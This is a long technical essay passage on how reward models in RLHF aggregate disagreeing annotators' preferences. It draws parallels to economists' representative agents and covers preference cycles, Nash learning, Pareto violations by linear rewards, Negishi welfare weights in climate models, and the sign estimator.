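A reward model doesn't see responses directly. It works from an embedding, a list of numbers that describes each response, and two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues ask what happens as the embedding becomes more detailed. They start from excess loss, which measures how much worse the scores predict annotators' choices than the true percentages would, and split it exactly into two parts:

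excess loss = D(true ‖ blurred) + D(blurred ‖ fitted)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much accuracy is lost by using one set of probabilities to predict events that follow another. The "blurred" percentages are the true ones averaged over responses with the same embedding. The first term is the embedding loss, the information that blurring destroys. The second is the agreement cost, which arises because no single set of scores can match even the blurred percentages.

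The two-thirds cycle shows how the two losses trade off. Suppose the embedding can't distinguish y1 from y3. Two thirds of annotators prefer y1 to y2 but only one third prefer y3 to y2, so the two comparisons average to 50%, which equal scores match exactly. The agreement loss is zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison, in natural-log units. If a better embedding separates all three responses, the embedding loss falls to zero, but the scores can't fit the cycle, so the agreement loss rises to about 0.057.

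A finer embedding separates responses that a coarser one treats as the same, which adds comparisons that the scores must fit. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the sum of log-odds around each three-way loop. They also prove that as an embedding gains detail, a lower bound on the embedding loss can only fall and a lower bound on the agreement cost can only rise.

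Dong and colleagues tested the idea on Jester, a collection of joke ratings; Sushi, in which people ranked types of sushi; and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot dialogues. They described the items using pretrained text encoders and gave one score to each group of items with the same embedding. In all three datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the embedding gained dimensions. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. The results are plotted without listed values, so the tests establish the direction of the effects better than their size.

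A finer embedding can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one by giving equal scores to the responses it has separated. With perfect fitting, then, the total can't rise as detail increases, and in the cycle example it stays at 0.057. The low point in the middle is therefore not a case for cruder reward models. Where the total does rise, something else must contribute, such as incomplete fitting or the limits that the theorem places on the scores. In the tests of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, Dong and colleagues kept the chatbot fixed instead of retraining it for each embedding. The decomposition does establish that some of the error comes from the population and that more detail about the responses can't remove it.

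### What a poor fit means

Kirman's fourth charge, that a bad fit doesn't show which assumption failed, also applies to reward models. Fitting a reward model to data tests two assumptions together: that the Bradley–Terry formula correctly describes how a preference turns into a choice, and that there is one preference for the single score to represent.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models. It compares these votes with 2,000 simulated sets drawn from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, and rejects at the 1 percent level the hypothesis that one score per language model generated them. The paper attributes this result to each voter's limited attention, but acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same result.

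*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether the formula fails when the two models compared are similar. Given their results against other models, Llama 3 70B should beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 60.3 percent of decisive votes, but it won 64.7 percent. Between versions of the same model, votes were as lopsided as the formula would predict if the score gap were 37 percent larger.

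Votes between sibling models may be easier to predict than votes between a sibling and another model for either of two reasons. Siblings differ in only a few details, so an individual voter can easily pick out the better one. Or voters may disagree with each other about a style the siblings share, which makes comparisons with other models less predictable but doesn't affect comparisons between the siblings. Bakshi and colleagues say that Arena votes can't separate the two explanations.

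Economists assumed that each individual had preferences, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some annotations express no preference, because people often make up an answer on the spot when a question is unfamiliar or value-laden. In their experiments on two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. It also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators leaned in a particular direction, so collecting more annotations of the same kind would not remove the bias.

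A cycle also does not prove that the preferences came from more than one judge. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked individual language models to judge long answers to questions, and found cycles in each model's verdicts, at rates from 4.7 percent for GPT-4o to 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers need to know who made each judgment to tell whether cycles come from individuals or from pooling.

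### How often people's preferences cycle

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) kept that record in *TASTE*. Two panels of five professional designers compared the outputs of four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The majority preferences formed cycles on between 5 and 12 of the 80 prompts, depending on the criterion. No individual designer's choices formed a cycle, so these cycles came entirely from combining the designers' choices.

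Zhu and colleagues made the same calculation for older datasets, drawing four items and five raters at a time:

| Preferences | Sets of four items with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images (HPSv2) | 6.0% |
| Graphic designs, by criterion | 6.2% to 15.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films (MovieLens) | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Cycles are therefore fairly common in small panels, but less common than if people ranked items at random. Zhu and colleagues infer that the designers share a weak common ordering, with individual noise on top, and that the low rates rule out opposing factions. But a low cycle rate is compatible with deep disagreement, including opposing factions. If five raters split into two factions, each with its own agreed ranking, the larger faction wins every comparison and no cycle can occur. The 55–45 population above consists only of two factions, and its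 majorities are perfectly consistent.

These rates also depend heavily on how many options people compare. *Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (2023) simulates 10,000 voters with random rankings and finds inconsistent majorities in 9 percent of cases with three options and 69 percent with six. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under random rankings, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of responses grows. A chatbot can produce an almost unlimited number of responses to a prompt, so there may well be a cycle among them. Real rankings aren't random, though, and a cycle among poor responses matters little if some other response beats them all. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every rival in one selection of Arena models, even though the models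 had no consistent overall order.

Cycles played a small role in the largest test, where Bakshi and colleagues found that models able to represent them predicted new votes among the 1.8 million Arena votes hardly any better than models that weren't. The earlier *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that when one Arena model beat a second and the second beat a third, the Bradley–Terry ranking kept all three in that order only 77 percent of the time. The other 23 percent is not a cycle rate, because a ranking can put three models in a different order even when there is no cycle, as the scores for A, B and C do.

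Arena scores average over many prompts, while a reward model scores responses to one prompt at a time, so cycles on particular prompts could disappear in the average. Research on reward models for cyclic preferences has not settled how common such cycles are. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) both test their methods on cycles constructed by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness from one comparison to the next. The tests show that such models can learn a cycle when the data contain one.

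### Predicting a spread of scores

One reply is to predict a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) do this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, which studies "hidden context", meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity.

Suppose half of annotators would rate response A at 2 and the other half at −2. Everyone rates B at 0, C at 1 and D at 0.5, and each annotator picks whichever response they rate higher. A wins half of its comparisons with each of the others. D always beats B, always loses to C and splits evenly with A, so A and D have the same Borda score. An ordinary reward model gives them the same reward, even though annotators are split on A and all find D middling. A model that predicts a spread of scores for each response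 can give A a wide spread and D a narrow one. Developers can then see where a single score would hide a conflict and choose to penalize responses that some people would hate.

A spread still doesn't show whether the people who dislike A are the same people who like some other response. If each response has its own independent bell-shaped spread, a majority always prefers the one with the higher average, so such a model can't reproduce a Condorcet cycle. A wide spread could also come from one annotator who keeps changing their mind, which is Kirman's problem again. Developers must still decide whether to train on the average or on the low end of the spread, which amounts to deciding how much the unhappiest people count.

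Halpern and colleagues describe a method that keeps more of the structure by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' percentages. Three equally weighted reward models, one for each group, would reproduce the two-thirds cycle. The developer then has to decide how a chatbot should use three targets instead of one.

### Doing without scores

Nash learning from human feedback drops the score altogether. Developers train a model that takes two responses and predicts what share of annotators would prefer the first, with no requirement that these predictions fit a ranking. They then look for a policy, meaning a rule for how often the chatbot gives each response, that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

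choose π to maximize the minimum over π′ of P(π over π′)

P(π over π′) is the chance that an annotator prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Without further constraints, a response from the solution has at least a 50% chance of being preferred to one from any other policy. In practice, developers approximate the solution by training a chatbot against versions of itself, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

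For the two-thirds cycle, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. In an uneven cycle, where 60 percent prefer y1 to y2, 70 percent prefer y2 to y3 and 80 percent prefer y3 to y1, the chatbot should give y1 a third of the time, y2 half the time and y3 a sixth of the time. When one response beats every other by a majority, the chatbot should always give that response.

Halpern and colleagues report a result that favours Nash learning even for someone who cares about average utility. Suppose each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let η measure how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility. Comparisons lose information about how strongly people feel, so any method can end up with less average utility than the best available policy. For large η, the best policy's average utility is, in the worst case, at least about η times that of the Borda winner. It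 is at most about η/2 times that of Nash learning, and no method that gets one comparison from each annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio.

Nash learning therefore avoids forcing a cycle into a ranking, but the annotators still disagree. Whichever response the chatbot gives in the two-thirds cycle, there is another response that two thirds of annotators prefer. The method also pools everyone's preferences into one table of percentages, and Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies of a response can change the solution.

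The choice between Nash learning and a reward model matters even when there are no cycles. In the 55–45 population, A beats both other responses, so Nash learning always gives A. A developer who switches from a reward model to Nash learning therefore replaces the response that nobody ranks last with one that 45 percent of people rank last.

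## How a stand-in can prefer what everyone rejects

Kirman's third charge is that a representative may prefer situation a to situation b when everyone it represents prefers b to a. This can happen even if the representative predicts total choices perfectly. Kirman credits the first numerical example to a 1984 paper by the economist Michael Jerison, and illustrates the idea with a diagram of two people facing two budgets. The representative in the diagram matches the pair's total purchases only at those two budgets. Under the stricter test in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison 1997), the representative must match total purchases at all prices and all levels of total income, and it can still disagree with everyone.

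### Too little compensation

Jerison's main example has two consumers and two goods. We'll call the consumers Carl and Dana, and the goods meat and potatoes. Carl and Dana each have an income of 100, and both goods cost 1 per unit. Carl readily substitutes one good for the other and spends about 81 percent of his income on meat. Dana always eats three units of meat with one of potatoes, so she buys 75 units of meat and 25 of potatoes.

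Now the price of meat doubles. Dana needs an income of 175 to keep buying the same meals (75 × 2 + 25). Carl can offset part of the increase by switching to potatoes, but he was buying more meat to begin with, and he also needs 175. With these preferences, the pair has a representative that agrees with them, since it also needs 75 percent more income to be as well off as before.

Jerison then changes the example so that if Carl and Dana became slightly worse off than at the start, each would buy far less meat and live mostly on potatoes. This doesn't affect how either of them compares the original situation with one where meat costs 2 and their income is 175, so both still need 175. But it greatly reduces the income the representative needs.

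We can see why by raising the price of meat in small steps. A consumer buying 78 units needs about 0.78 more income to make up for a price rise of 0.01. The representative buys the average of what Carl and Dana buy, so the compensation it needs at each step depends on how much meat they are buying at that point.

At every price between 1 and 2, Carl needs slightly more income than Dana to stay as well off as before. At a price of 1.5, for example, he needs 138.7 and she needs 137.5. As the price starts to rise, the representative's compensation, shared equally, falls between the two amounts and leaves Carl a little short, so he cuts back on meat. The pair now buys less meat, so the next price increase adds less compensation. This leaves Carl further short and soon leaves Dana short too. She then gives up meat as well, and further price increases require almost no compensation. By the time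 the price reaches 2, Jerison calculates, the representative needs an income of only 112.

Suppose the price of meat doubles and both incomes rise to 140. The representative prefers the new situation because 140 is more than 112, but Carl and Dana both prefer the old one because 140 is less than 175. They have stopped buying meat because they are poorer, but a single household that didn't much mind going without meat would make the same total purchases.

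### How large the disagreement can be

The example works because Carl and Dana differ in how willing they are to substitute one good for the other. Jerison proved in 1984 that the representative must be indifferent between two situations if small changes in prices and income can lead from one to the other while keeping everyone exactly as well off throughout. No such path exists here because, with equal incomes, Carl and Dana cannot both stay at their original standard of living when meat costs 1.5.

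It also requires odd preferences. Potatoes are an inferior good for both people, who buy more of them as they get poorer. They are even a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. Jerison shows that if people's shares of total income are fixed and they buy more of every good as they get richer, the disagreement can't be large for the price changes economists usually study.

Total purchases set another limit. If the population could have afforded b's total purchases in situation a with money to spare, at least one person must prefer a. If everyone were at least as well off in b, each person's purchases in b would cost, at a's prices, at least their whole income in a, since otherwise they could have bought something better in a. The population's total purchases in b would then cost at least its whole income in a, leaving no money to spare.

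Jerison uses this argument to bound the disagreement. For a representative that spends fixed shares of its income on two goods, the compensation it needs when one price doubles can't differ from what the actual consumers need by more than about 6 percent. An economist can calculate such bounds from total demand, without knowing individual preferences.

The disagreement is also small in a well-known macroeconomic case. Lucas calculated in 1987 that a representative household would give up 42 percent of its initial consumption to raise consumption growth from 3 to 6 percent a year. Jerison asked whether this surprisingly strong preference for growth could come from a representative that misrepresents everyone. He built two examples with similar representatives and chose the other details to make the disagreement as large as he could, but it reached only 2.2 percent in one and just under 3.4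 percent in the other. In his 1984 example, less than 0.5 percent of total income would have been enough to make the representative agree with the people it represents.

Jerison therefore thinks that banishing representative consumers from economics on these grounds would go too far. I think that is right, but the bounds justify the welfare judgment in such cases, and the representative's success at predicting purchases wouldn't be enough without them. The bounds also assume that the population has a positive representative, and many populations don't have one.

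A representative that never goes against a unanimous preference can serve as a normative representative in a limited sense. Its preferences then agree with some social welfare function, which ranks situations by how well off each person is. A policymaker may reasonably favour a different social welfare function, since the representative's preferences tend to give more weight to richer people. The existence of a representative also doesn't show that the distribution of income is good. Like Samuelson's households, a population has a representative if a planner always distributes income optimally according to some social welfare function. But Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a population can have a representative even if its distribution of income isn't optimal according to any social welfare function.

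Economists can avoid the problem by keeping track of who chose what. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, use each person's past choices to assess whether a proposed allocation could be efficient. Their partial rankings leave some options unranked when the choices don't give enough information to compare them. This method ranks fewer options than one based on a representative agent, but its rankings are based on what the individuals chose.

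### A reward that falls as everyone's favourite qualities rise

Reward models can also go against a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are linear in a fixed embedding, meaning that each reward is a weighted sum of the numbers describing a response. They assume each annotator's preferences also have this form, so a linear reward could represent any one annotator perfectly. They call the problem of combining such preferences into one linear reward "linear social choice".

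Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model can violate the Pareto principle. So can one fitted with any of a broad class of other methods that penalize disagreement with annotators, as long as the penalty is convex, meaning that it grows at a steady or increasing rate with the disagreement. Their proof uses six responses, in two sets of three that are almost copies of each other. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a recipe that needs only four.

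In an example built from the recipe, each response has two features, detail and caution. Two thirds of annotators always prefer the more detailed response, and the other third always prefer the more cautious one. Every annotator compares every pair.

| Response | Detail | Caution | Score from the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.002 |
| C | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.53 |
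| D | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.87 |

B is more detailed and more cautious than A, so everyone prefers B, but A gets the higher score.

Any linear reward with moderate weights gives A and B almost the same score, because their features are almost the same. The fit therefore depends on how far C and D score above them. Two thirds of annotators prefer D to C, and prefer both to A and B, so the best scores are about 0.5 for C and 0.9 for D. Only a weight of about −1 on each feature produces these scores. For C, this gives −1.52 + 2.04 = 0.52. The fitted reward therefore falls as either detail or caution rises, although some annotators want more of each and nobody wants less of either.

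The mistake about A and B is harmless in itself, since the responses are nearly identical and their scores differ by only 0.002. The weights are more worrying, because developers use a reward model to score responses that no annotator has seen. A response with 1 unit of detail and 1 of caution would score about −1.9, even though everyone would prefer it to A. Training a chatbot on this reward would push it away from such responses.

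The restriction to linear rewards causes this failure. If each response could have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit would rank responses by Borda score, which satisfies unanimity. Suppose everyone prefers B to A. Anyone who prefers A to some third response also prefers B to it, so B does at least as well as A against every other response. B also wins their direct comparison, so its Borda score must be higher. In the example, B would rank level with C and well above A.

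### The same outcome from different causes

Jerison's representative and the linear reward both rank something that everyone prefers below the alternative. Jerison's representative does this even though it predicts total purchases perfectly, while the linear reward does it because it predicts badly. It implies that about half of annotators will choose B over A, when all of them do. A reward model that predicted every percentage correctly could not reverse a unanimous preference between two responses, because it would predict that 100 percent of annotators choose the one they all prefer.

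Jerison's reversal can occur even when the representative agent predicts purchases perfectly, because shoppers never choose directly between one set of prices and incomes and another. An economist has to infer which situation they prefer from what they buy in each. Annotators do choose directly between responses, so a developer can check for a reversal on any pair that annotators have compared. The economic example is a closer parallel for pairs that nobody has compared, where accurate predictions on other pairs don't guarantee that the response people would prefer gets the higher score.

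The linear failure can occur with a single annotator, as Hollender and Kraiczy show in an example that limits the overall size of the weights. The fit puts nearly all the available weight on the feature that distinguishes one response from two others, which are nearly alike. This leaves too little weight on the feature the annotator cares about most, so the reward ranks those two responses in the wrong order. When several annotators disagree, their disagreement limits the weights even without an explicit cap, because the fit heavily penalizes a large weight when some annotators prefer the opposite. Disagreement is therefore one cause of the failure, but the basic problem is that the reward can't fit every comparison, and the fit favors the larger or more common differences.

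### Changing the reward or the data

A more flexible reward, such as a quadratic one, would avoid the failure in the four-response example. It could give those responses any scores, so its best fit would put B above A. But Hollender and Kraiczy prove that for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, the failure recurs with some other set of responses. Their construction needs 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and limits on their parameters, and conjecture that it extends to larger networks. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how often a large reward model would make such a mistake.

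These results also assume a fixed embedding, whereas developers can train the embedding along with the reward. That may help, but Dong and colleagues prove that it is not guaranteed to find the best balance between describing responses in detail and fitting a single score to people who disagree.

In five of the six comparisons in the four-response example, one response has more detail and the other more caution. In the sixth, between A and B, one response has more of both, but only by a tiny amount. Hollender and Kraiczy also consider data in which the compared pairs differ in every possible direction equally often and by the same amount. They prove that the best linear reward then respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about responses outside the data. If the sizes of the differences vary with direction, the guarantee no longer holds.

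Developers can make the sizes equal by rescaling each difference before fitting. Balancing the directions is harder and may require giving some comparisons more weight or collecting new ones. A real embedding has hundreds of dimensions or more, so developers could at best approximate the theorem's ideal. Even ideal data don't guarantee that the reward will agree with majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should, because a reward that always followed the majority would switch completely from one group's preferences to the other's when the first group's share fell from 51 to 49 percent.

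### Writing unanimity into the rules

Another approach is to require the reward to respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues found that no rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of responses can guarantee this when the final ranking must come from a linear reward, although several such rules do in the classical setting.

They therefore propose a rule that considers only rankings that some linear reward could produce and that respect every unanimous preference, as the Pareto principle requires. It fills the ranking from the top down. For each place, it picks the response that beats the most rivals by a majority, among those that can still go there. The rule follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear reward can do so. But it assumes that each annotator's preferences are linear. Otherwise, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference.

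Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption. They let each response's score depart from the linear formula by a correction of its own:

score = weighted sum of features + correction

A computer then removes cycles from the majority preferences, keeping as many of these preferences as it can. It finds the weights and corrections that satisfy the remaining majority preferences and every unanimous preference with the smallest total correction. If the total correction is large, the features are a poor basis for expressing what the annotators agree on.

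The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so they cannot be applied to a new one. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which adds a penalty whenever the weighted sum alone does not rank a pair correctly by a set margin. This version allows somewhat larger corrections to get better weights.

They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups of people discussing political questions. In each group, five people had ranked four statements. Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 questions at a time, described each statement with 768 numbers, and counted how often the weighted sum alone reversed a preference:

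| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Added penalty for the weighted sum | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The Pareto failure therefore occurs with real preferences, though not often. The ordinary linear fit reversed about one unanimous preference in 45, and the best alternative reversed about one in 230. The majority column fell much more, but this is harder to interpret because overruling a narrow majority can be defensible, as in the 55–45 population.

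Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals among the same preferences they used to find the weights. Their results show that a linear reward can agree with these groups far more often than the usual fit does, but they don't show that it would do as well on new questions.

Unanimity is also much easier to reach among five people than among thousands. The percentages in the table imply that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, and in a large population there might be almost none. Hollender and Kraiczy think that the Pareto principle matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in methods that train a chatbot to be helpful, honest and harmless. A violation there would give the higher reward to a response that is worse by all three standards.

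## The hidden weights on different people

People rarely all prefer the same policy or chatbot response. When one person gains and another loses, anyone building a collective objective must decide how much the gain counts against the loss. Welfare weights set how much each person's utility counts. Any objective that depends on people's utilities contains these weights, even if nobody wrote them down. A person's weight is how much the objective rises when their utility rises slightly and everyone else's stays fixed.

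### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a collective objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it meets three conditions:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The collective ranking of gambles also follows an expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective ranking.

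Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only ticket to a concert. Each gets utility 1 from hearing all of it, 0.5 from hearing half and 0 from missing it. Both are indifferent between tossing a coin for the ticket and hearing half each. The third condition therefore requires the collective ranking to rate these options equally. The second condition makes the coin toss worth the average of its two outcomes. Half a concert each must therefore be worth the average of "Ann hears it all" and "Bob hears it all", so the ranking cannot add a bonus for sharing. Similar arguments rule out every formula except a weighted sum.

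The three conditions don't determine the weights. Adding the Pareto principle rules out negative ones, and requiring the collective ranking to treat everyone alike makes them equal. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use the equal-weights version to justify average utility as the target when a chatbot learns from many people. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns gambles, whereas their utilities describe outcomes that are certain.

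Even equal weights don't settle how much each person counts, because a person's choices don't fix the scale of their utility numbers. Doubling all of Ann's utilities changes none of her choices, but it doubles her influence on the sum. Somebody has to decide when a gain to Ann is as large as a gain to Bob, and the theorem gives no way to do it.

The second condition is also controversial. With equal weights, total utility is 1 whether Ann gets the ticket outright or a coin toss decides who gets it. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer because it gives Bob a chance. Anyone who agrees must give up the second condition, because they value the coin toss more than either of its outcomes.

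### Weights that leave everyone where they are

The complete-markets representative also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, but nobody chooses its weights on ethical grounds. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive equilibrium maximizes such a sum if the weights are right. If moving a little consumption from one person to another would raise the sum, the equilibrium would not be the maximum. So at the equilibrium, a small extra amount of consumption must add equally to the sum whoever gets it:

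weight × marginal utility of consumption = the same number for everyone

Each person's Negishi weight is therefore inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption. If utility is the logarithm of consumption c, marginal utility is 1/c and the weight is proportional to c, so a person who consumes 50 times as much as another gets 50 times the weight. If marginal utility falls faster, in proportion to c^(−1.5), the richer person gets about 354 times the weight.

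Suppose a policy takes 0.01 units from a person who consumes 50 units and prevents a loss of 0.005 units for a person who consumes 1. With log utility, the rich person loses about 0.0002 of utility and the poor person gains about 0.005, which is 25 times as much. With Negishi weights of 50 and 1, the weighted loss is 0.01 and the weighted gain is 0.005, so the policy fails. For small changes like these, maximizing the weighted sum is the same as maximizing total money.

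### Negishi weights in climate models

These weights have influenced estimates of how much countries should charge for carbon emissions. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) reports that William Nordhaus and Zili Yang used them in their 1996 model RICE, which divides the world into regions and gives each a representative agent. Other well-known climate-economy models, including MERGE, REMIND and WITCH, use them too.

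A model that maximized the unweighted sum of utilities would move large amounts of consumption or capital from rich regions to poor ones, which Nordhaus and Yang considered politically unrealistic. They also wanted the same carbon price everywhere, because a uniform price reduces emissions at the lowest monetary cost. They therefore recalculated the weights for every period so that an extra dollar counted the same in every region.

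Elizabeth Stanton and colleagues objected in 2009 that such models treat people as though "human welfare is more valuable in the richer parts of the world". In 2011 Stanton added that the models are inconsistent. Their comparisons between periods assume that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, but the weights cancel this assumption in comparisons between regions. Stanton also complained that modellers tend to present the weights as a technical matter, if they mention them at all.

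Other economists found a fault that doesn't depend on ethics. Recalculating the weights every period changes how the model trades off the present against the future, so regions don't save the amounts their stated preferences imply. The outcome is inefficient, although efficiency was the main attraction of Negishi's theorem.

Nordhaus replied in 2013 that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has "no compelling normative properties". On this view, the weighted sum is only a positive representative, a way to compute what markets would do. This position is consistent, but it gives up the claim that the resulting carbon price is best for the world. Lang notes that anyone who wants to draw policy advice from the model has to justify its weights separately.

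Some defenders of Negishi weights also argue that governments can choose the efficient carbon price first and deal with inequality through transfers. Lang answers that the two questions can't be separated this way, because how much people will pay to avoid climate change depends on their income, so the efficient amount of emissions reduction depends on who holds the wealth. Setting the carbon price with Negishi weights and then making large transfers would leave the world with the wrong price for its new distribution of wealth.

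Lang reran RICE with equal weights on everyone and no transfers. With a single worldwide price, the 2025 carbon price was about 15 percent higher than under Negishi weights. When the price could differ between regions, rich regions had higher prices and poor regions lower ones, and cumulative emissions were 21 percent lower. The uniform price rose mainly because of Africa, which has the highest marginal climate damages and the fastest population growth in the model. The uniform price best for Africa is more than twice the Negishi price, but Negishi weights give Africans' losses little influence.

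Lang proves that equal weights raise the uniform price, and so make policy stricter, only if poorer countries prefer a higher price than richer ones do. He compares Negishi weighting to "one dollar, one vote" and equal weighting, roughly, to "one person, one vote".

### How comparisons discount strong preferences

RLHF's fitting procedure has no counterpart to income, and each annotator's pick usually has the same influence on the reward model. However, weighting picks equally is not the same as weighting each unit of utility equally.

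Suppose 80 percent of people gain 1 unit of utility if a chatbot gives response A instead of B, and the other 20 percent lose 10. Average utility favours B, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. Now suppose each person picks between the responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own utilities. People in the majority pick A 73.1 percent of the time, and people in the minority pick it 0.005 percent of the time. The overall share for A is

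0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.585

The reward model therefore puts A 0.34 above B, although A's average utility is 1.2 lower.

Raising the stakes for the minority barely changes A's share, because they already pick B nearly every time. If they stood to lose 1,000 instead of 10, A's share would still be 58.5 percent. B has the higher average utility once the minority exceeds 9.1 percent of the population, but the reward model scores B higher only when the minority exceeds 31.6 percent of annotators.

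Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for this effect. They assume that a person's utility depends on features of the response, such as its length or politeness, and write β for the list of numbers that describes how much the person cares about each feature. The target is the average of β over the population. They prove that if the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the usual fit points instead in the direction of

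average over people of w(β) × β, where w(β) = average over pairs of p(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the person picks the first response of a pair. If the person is indifferent between the two, p(1 − p) is 0.25. It is 0.20 if the responses differ by 1 unit of utility, and 0.00005 if they differ by 10. The fit thus gives more weight to people who are unsure than to people who are sure.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that in the limit the people who care most have no influence on the fit. But their formula implies that these people keep some influence, because even someone with strong preferences finds some pairs of responses nearly tied. Take two people who care about the same features, one of them ten times as strongly. If the utility gap between two responses is typically about 1 for the milder person, w is 0.207 for that person and 0.039 for the other. The stronger preferences therefore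 have about 1.9 times the influence instead of ten times, and they would never have twice the influence however strong they became.

The formula also makes the questionable assumption that consistency measures how much people care. An annotator may be certain which of two summaries is shorter but not care much which one they get, and may waver over medical advice that matters to them a lot. If so, giving less weight to the people who are most certain could bring the reward closer to average utility. Choices alone can't show whether consistency reflects how much people care, for the same reason that they can't show how to compare Ann's gains with Bob's.

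### Following the majority of picks

The sign estimator, proposed by Aouad and colleagues, changes only how the fit penalizes errors. Ordinary fitting chooses the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The sign estimator instead chooses the scores that most often rate the annotator's pick above the other response.

This recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every way of departing from the average view, equally many people depart in the opposite way. These departures cancel out, so the response with the higher average utility in each pair gets more than half the picks.

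Disagreement in the 80–20 example isn't symmetric. The average person loses 1.2 from A, but the majority's value for A is 2.2 above that average and the minority's is 8.8 below it. The sign estimator also ranks A first, because A gets 58.5 percent of the picks. In the earlier 55–45 population, it would rank A first, whereas ordinary fitting ranks B first. The sign estimator therefore has its own hidden weights, which match equal weights when disagreement is symmetric.

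Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated people. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions, then measured how likely it was to prefer one answer to another for 43,834 pairs. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. Ordinary fitting found a direction 63 degrees from the true one, and its ranking disagreed with average utility on about 12 percent of pairs. The sign estimator reduced these figures to 41 degrees and 8 percent.

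The simulated people didn't satisfy the symmetry condition, so the method can help without it. When Aouad and colleagues increased the preference variance twelvefold, disagreement rose to 18 percent for ordinary fitting and 11 percent for the sign estimator. But the simulated people began with fairly similar views. On a typical pair of answers, two people differed by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of picking the first. We can't learn from this test how often real populations contain a small group with a great deal to lose.

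### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call the person described by a pooled reward model a "mythical user". They ask how badly real users can fare when a chatbot serves the mythical one. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility a chatbot could have achieved to the average utility it does achieve. As before, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility.

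With one comparison from each person, no method can guarantee a lower distortion than Nash learning's, which is about η/2 for large η and exactly

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

This is about 1.08 when η is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10.

An example shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let η be 10, and suppose 4.8 percent of people get utility 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves their picks only 20 times as far from an even split. The two groups' picks therefore cancel out, and every comparison splits 50-50. Average utility is 0.048 for the special response and 0.0095 for each of the others, a fivefold difference. If there are many responses, no method could find the special one from these comparisons except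 by luck.

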